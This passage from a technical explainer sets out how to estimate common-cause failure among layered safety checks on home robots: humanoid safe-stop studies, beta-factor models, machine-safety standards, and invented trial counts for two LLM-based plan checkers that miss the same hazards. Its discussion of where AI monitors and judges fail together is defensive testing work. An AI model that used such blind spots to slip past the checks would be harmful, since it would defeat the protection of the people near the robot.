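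The researchers broke the communication link in four ways across 12 trials, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. The team left wider tests of reliability and stopping distance to a later study.

The humanoid's last layer of protection therefore relies on the same balancing software as the system it guards. If a faulty sensor or an error in that software makes the robot stagger toward someone, the stop command still goes to that software. The danger continues after the robot halts, because it stays upright only while the software keeps working.

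### Learning to stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses the question "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" It proposes a neural network that continuously estimates the answer, so that the robot can stop while it can still do so safely.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also trained the stop itself. Their stopping software sends speed commands to the network that already controls the robot's walking. Two other networks predict whether the stop will succeed, one by estimating the probability of success from past outcomes and the other by estimating the danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If either estimate is unfavorable, the robot stiffens its joints against movement and lets itself fall.

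In 179,650 simulated stops from poses unlike those in training, the robot came safely to rest 96.4% of the time. About one stop in 28 failed, which is far less reliable than a rating based on failures per billion hours would require. Success became much less likely at around 2 to 3 meters per second.

Requiring two networks to agree probably adds little protection over using one. The networks scored 0.971 and 0.969 separately at predicting which stops would succeed, and 0.972 combined, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both receive the same readings from the robot's body, and both learned from the same simulated stops.

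Limiting the robot's walking speed makes a successful stop more likely, and keeping people out of falling range reduces the harm if the stop fails. Neither helps much when a humanoid is bringing hot soup to a table with a toddler beside it. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base suits that job better, because it stays upright without power and can use a conventional emergency stop. Its gripper also has to hold on when the power goes off, or the robot will drop the soup during an emergency stop.

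## How can common-cause failure be estimated for a particular robot?

The emergency stop is the only layer for which engineers have a routine way to estimate common-cause failure, the failure of several layers through one shared cause. They use the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other channels. A channel is one of several parallel routes to the same safety action, such as either of two switches that can cut the power. The method was developed for hardware, and no published study appears to have measured a beta factor for a robot's learned checks. A developer can instead run the robot's own layers on the same hazardous cases and count the joint misses, although the number of cases limits how low a joint miss rate the test can confirm.

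### The beta factor

Suppose each of two channels fails on a fraction Q of the occasions when the robot needs it, and β is the beta factor. Then:

joint failure rate = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)²

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both channels at once, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If Q is 1% and β is 0.1, the joint failure rate is about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

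*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) separates a common-cause failure into a shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which it affects several components. In the soup kitchen, the cause is the rim that hides the spoon, and the coupling is the single scene model that every later check relies on. A developer can address either the cause or the coupling.

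With three or more channels, a single β assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* covers several models that relax this assumption. The multiple Greek letter model adds a separate probability that a cause which has disabled two channels also disables a third. The binomial failure rate model treats the shared cause as a shock that may disable some channels and not others. These models describe a robot with five layers better than a single β does, but they have more parameters. Werling and colleagues point out that rare failures provide very little data for estimating them.

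### A pass mark of 65 points

Two international standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, cover the safety functions of machines, and Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, explains that a manufacturer may choose between them. (In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation with rules on autonomous machines and the safe use of AI applies from 20 January 2027.)

ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist to score a design's measures against common-cause failure. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list some of the scores: 15 points for physically separating the signal paths, 20 for using different technologies or physical principles, and 15 for protection against excess voltage, pressure and current. A design with redundant channels needs 65 points out of 100. Two identical channels can therefore pass, since they lose only the 20 points for using different technologies or physical principles and can still score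 80.

Ding and colleagues use both standards in their method for assessing the stop equipment around a humanoid. They require the redundant parts to score at least 65 points, then use a β of 0.1 in the IEC 62061 calculation, a value they describe as conservative.

### Software in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have tried to extend the beta factor to software. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, analyzed a digital system that shuts down a reactor. It has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. All eight run the same program, but the inputs can differ between divisions. Each processor therefore belongs to two groups that could fail together, the full set of eight and the pair in its own division. The researchers gave each group its own beta factor and subtracted both from 1 to find the share of failures that are independent.

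Analysts set each β by grading eight defenses, including diversity, separation, testing and safety culture, from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, and β is their sum divided by a constant.

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| β for all eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| β for the two in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| Share of failures that are independent | 83% | 0.3% |

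By this estimate, a processor's software almost never fails alone. However, the figures come from graded judgments, not recorded failures. The original hardware scale stops at a β of 0.3, and Bao and colleagues stretched it to 0.999 for software and doubled the relative weight of redundancy and diversity. The high β for identical programs is therefore partly a result of how they adjusted the scale. Still, identical programs share their design mistakes, so it is hard to dispute that they tend to fail together.

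### Why hardware values mislead

A hardware channel usually fails because something in it breaks, but a learned check can miss a hazard while every part of it works as designed. Many of the defenses on the checklist don't address this kind of failure. For example, a developer could earn most of the points for separation by putting the plan checker on its own computer, with separate wiring and a protected power supply, even though the checker would still read the same scene model as the rule layer.

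The checklist also counts using components from different manufacturers as diversity. This makes sense for switches, because two manufacturers' switches may not share the same weak spring, but much less sense for language models, because changing the vendor made little difference to the overlap between Yang's judges of computer commands. A β of 0.1 would have been far too optimistic for the two judges with a conditional miss rate of 49%.

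A learned check has no single β that a developer could look up. How much its failures overlap with another check's depends on the hazards in the test. The overlap may be small for metal in microwaves and large for children behind counters.

### Running the test

A developer who wants figures for one particular robot has to measure them. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Collect hazardous cases that resemble what the robot will meet, and keep them from the people who tune the checks.
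2. Run every layer on every case, and record each verdict even if an earlier layer has already blocked the plan.
3. Log the exact model version that answers each call.
4. Repeat some of the runs with nothing changed, to learn how much the verdicts vary by chance.
5. Group the cases by difficulty and compare the checks within each group.
6. Assemble the stack and run the cases through it as the robot would.

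The second step needs a test mode that keeps running the checks after a refusal, because a working robot stops at the first one. Its ordinary logs show how often the plan checker misses unsafe instructions that the instruction check also missed, but not how often it misses those the instruction check caught. Developers need both rates to tell whether the plan checker tends to miss the same instructions as the instruction check or is weak in general. Testing the motion filter also requires a simulator to carry out the blocked plans, so that the filter has commands to check.

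Yang's experience shows why the third step is needed. The older version that stood in for one of the judges judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud and database collection, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Comparing the two collections would therefore have partly meant comparing two models. Specifying a model by name in a settings file does not prevent this, because a vendor can point the same name at a new version.

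Chance variation can be large relative to the miss rates. When Yang had three judges assess about 100 actions again, one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 6% and 12% of the results changed from catch to miss or the reverse. The different batch size means these were not exact repeats, but a developer should expect similar variation. Running the same check twice gives a baseline for judging its correlation with other checks. If check A's misses in two runs have a phi of 0.6, then a phi of 0.39 between A and another check is about two-thirds of what an exact copy of A would show.

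For the fifth step, Yang scored each action's difficulty as the share of checks that missed it, excluding the two being compared. When the scores came only from judges, difficulty accounted for 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review. Including the rule layer lowered the range to 32% to 48%, because its misses are a weak indicator of which actions are hard for a judge. A robot with two checks has no others to provide a score, so its developer would have to run a few extra models just to score difficulty.

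The last step covers what side-by-side tests leave out, such as one layer changing the next layer's input.

### An example with 300 trials

In this invented example, a developer runs two plan checkers, A and B, on 300 hazardous trials. Both checkers use the same language model with different prompts and read the same scene model.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 12 | 18 | 30 |
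| A catches | 12 | 258 | 270 |
| Total | 24 | 276 | 300 |

The next table applies the measures from earlier sections to these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses expected if independent | 300 × 0.10 × 0.08 | 2.4 |
| Phi | (0.04 − 0.10 × 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) | 0.39 |
| B's conditional miss rate | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| A's conditional miss rate | 12 / 24 | 50% |
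| Layers' worth | ln(0.04) / ln(√(0.10 × 0.08)) | 1.33 |

Both layers missed the same hazard five times as often as would be expected if they failed independently. Together they are equivalent to 1.33 independent layers, where the lowest possible value, 1.05, would mean that A missed every hazard B missed. Adding A to B is still worthwhile because it halves the number of missed hazards, from 24 to 12.

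A β of 0.1 would have predicted about five joint misses. Working backward from the 12 observed gives a β of roughly 0.4.

These results are less precise than they look. The joint miss rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 6.9%. Assuming the checks' own miss rates are exact, that range corresponds to between 1.1 and 1.6 layers. B's conditional miss rate could be anywhere from 23% to 59%, because it rests on only 30 cases. The data easily rule out independence, which would give a joint rate of 0.8%, but they can't show whether a different second checker with a conditional miss rate of 30% would be better than B.

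### Finding the cause of the joint misses

The 12 joint misses could come from the shared scene model, from a gap in the shared language model's knowledge, or from cases that are hard for any checker. Comparing trials in which the scene model was right with trials in which it was wrong could overstate the number of misses caused by perception errors. A VLM is more likely to describe a scene correctly when the room is bright and tidy, and such scenes may also be easier for the checkers, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from difficulty instead.

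Fault injection separates cause from correlation by changing one thing deliberately and leaving the rest alone. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with an example from driving. In its invented data, a car's camera detects bright objects more reliably, but only because sunny weather both brightens objects and helps detection in other ways. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the images would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. An adjustment based on the actual effect of brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

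The developer first corrects the scene model by hand for each of the 12 joint misses. If at least one checker now catches a case, that suggests shared perception caused the joint miss. The developer then gives checker B a different language model, and any remaining case that is then caught suggests shared knowledge was the cause.

Testing every combination is better still. In one example, Werling and colleagues simulated data from a known formula in which three of four driving conditions affected a sensor. When they varied the conditions one at a time over 100 experiments, they found only two of the three. With 96 experiments spread over every combination, they found all three and also found that two of them interacted. The robot needs only four combinations. The table gives invented counts of the joint misses that remain.

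| | B keeps its model | B gets a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Scene model unchanged | 11 | 9 |
| Scene model corrected | 5 | 2 |

The first cell is a plain rerun, in which one of the 12 misses disappeared with nothing changed, so the fair starting point is 11. Correcting the scene model removes six of these, changing B's model removes two, and doing both removes nine. Because nine is more than six plus two, at least one hazard gets through unless the developer fixes both problems. It might be a gilded bowl that the scene model lists as plain and that the original language model would approve even if it were listed correctly. The two remaining misses may be hard for any checker, or both language models may have the same gap.

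Fixing most of these misses requires better perception, and switching to a second vendor's model would do little by itself. The new model might also be better or worse overall, so the developer should run it on all 300 trials and count any hazards that B caught with the old model but misses with the new one.

A developer can also test for common-cause failure by deliberately introducing a fault. The developer takes cases that the safety checks block because of a hazard, such as a metal spoon, deletes the spoon from the scene model, and counts how many cases the checks still block. If they block none, no layer has another way to detect the spoon. This test doesn't require cases where every layer failed without an introduced fault, so it is useful even when such failures are rare.

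### The limit on testing

A developer may run all the trials and see no joint misses, but that does not establish a joint miss rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Gottschalk and colleagues use the same derivation for self-driving cars. The next table lists roughly how many trials a developer needs to show that the joint miss rate is below a chosen limit.

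| Limit on the joint miss rate | Trials needed with no joint miss | Trials needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

For a single best estimate, Werling and colleagues add one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. After 300 trials without a failure, this gives 1/302, or 0.33%, whereas an estimate of zero would imply that failure is impossible.

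The limit applies to the mixture of hazards in the test. If the 300 trials cover six types of hazard equally, each type has 50, and no joint misses in the scald trials would still be compatible with a joint miss rate of about 6% for scalds. The trials must also be representative and independent. Three thousand rewordings of one request to heat soup with a spoon in it are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Gottschalk and colleagues make a similar allowance for video by assuming that a car must travel between one and ten meters before a new frame counts as fresh evidence.

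Whether a joint miss rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on how often the robot meets a hazard. A household robot that meets one hazard a day would have a joint miss about once in three years, and ten thousand such robots would together have about ten joint misses a day.

Testing the layers separately reduces the number of trials needed only if the developer assumes that the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, a joint miss rate below 0.1% requires each of two checks to miss less than about 3.2%, which about 120 clean trials per check would show. In the driving example, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that splitting perception into two independent systems would cut the data needed from 1.5 trillion labeled images to 52 million, under their most favorable assumptions. But if the two checks each miss 3.2% with a phi of 0.4, their joint miss rate is about 1.3%, 13 times the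 limit. Proving that phi is low would require enough extra testing to cancel the saving.

### Filling the gaps with a causal model

A causal Bayesian network can partly replace trials that are impractical to run. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Gansch and colleagues recommend having experts draw the arrows and estimating the probabilities from data. An ordinary fault tree assumes that its basic events are independent, whereas a network can include one cause that affects several of them.

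Suppose a robot looks for a toddler with a camera and a lidar, and steam from a pan is present in 10% of hazardous cases. Each sensor misses the toddler 20% of the time in steam and 1% of the time in clear air, or 2.9% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.08%. A network with an arrow from steam to each sensor gives:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.41%

That is about five times as high. The developer needs only a few hundred trials in each condition to estimate each sensor's miss rate, whereas confirming the clear-air joint rate of 0.01% directly would take about 30,000. The developer avoids those trials by building the network on the assumption that steam is the only shared cause of the sensors' misses.

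A network can also show which shared cause to address first. In another example with invented data, Gansch and colleagues trace the effect of heavy traffic on a car with two sensors. The combined system is nearly ten times as likely to miss an object in heavy traffic as in light traffic. About 82% of the increase comes from traffic's effect on the second sensor alone, 2% comes from objects being hidden from the first sensor, and the rest arises only when both effects occur together. An engineer would therefore improve the second sensor's performance in traffic before moving the first to get a better view.

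These answers are reliable only if the experts include every important shared cause in the diagram and the developer has data on those causes or some other valid way to separate their effects. If grease on a shared cover also impairs both the camera and the lidar but the diagram has no arrows for it, the calculated joint miss rate will be too low. A developer can check individual arrows by fault injection, for instance by smearing the cover with grease and rerunning both detectors, but only for causes that someone has thought of. Gansch and colleagues have not yet tested their method on data from a real system.
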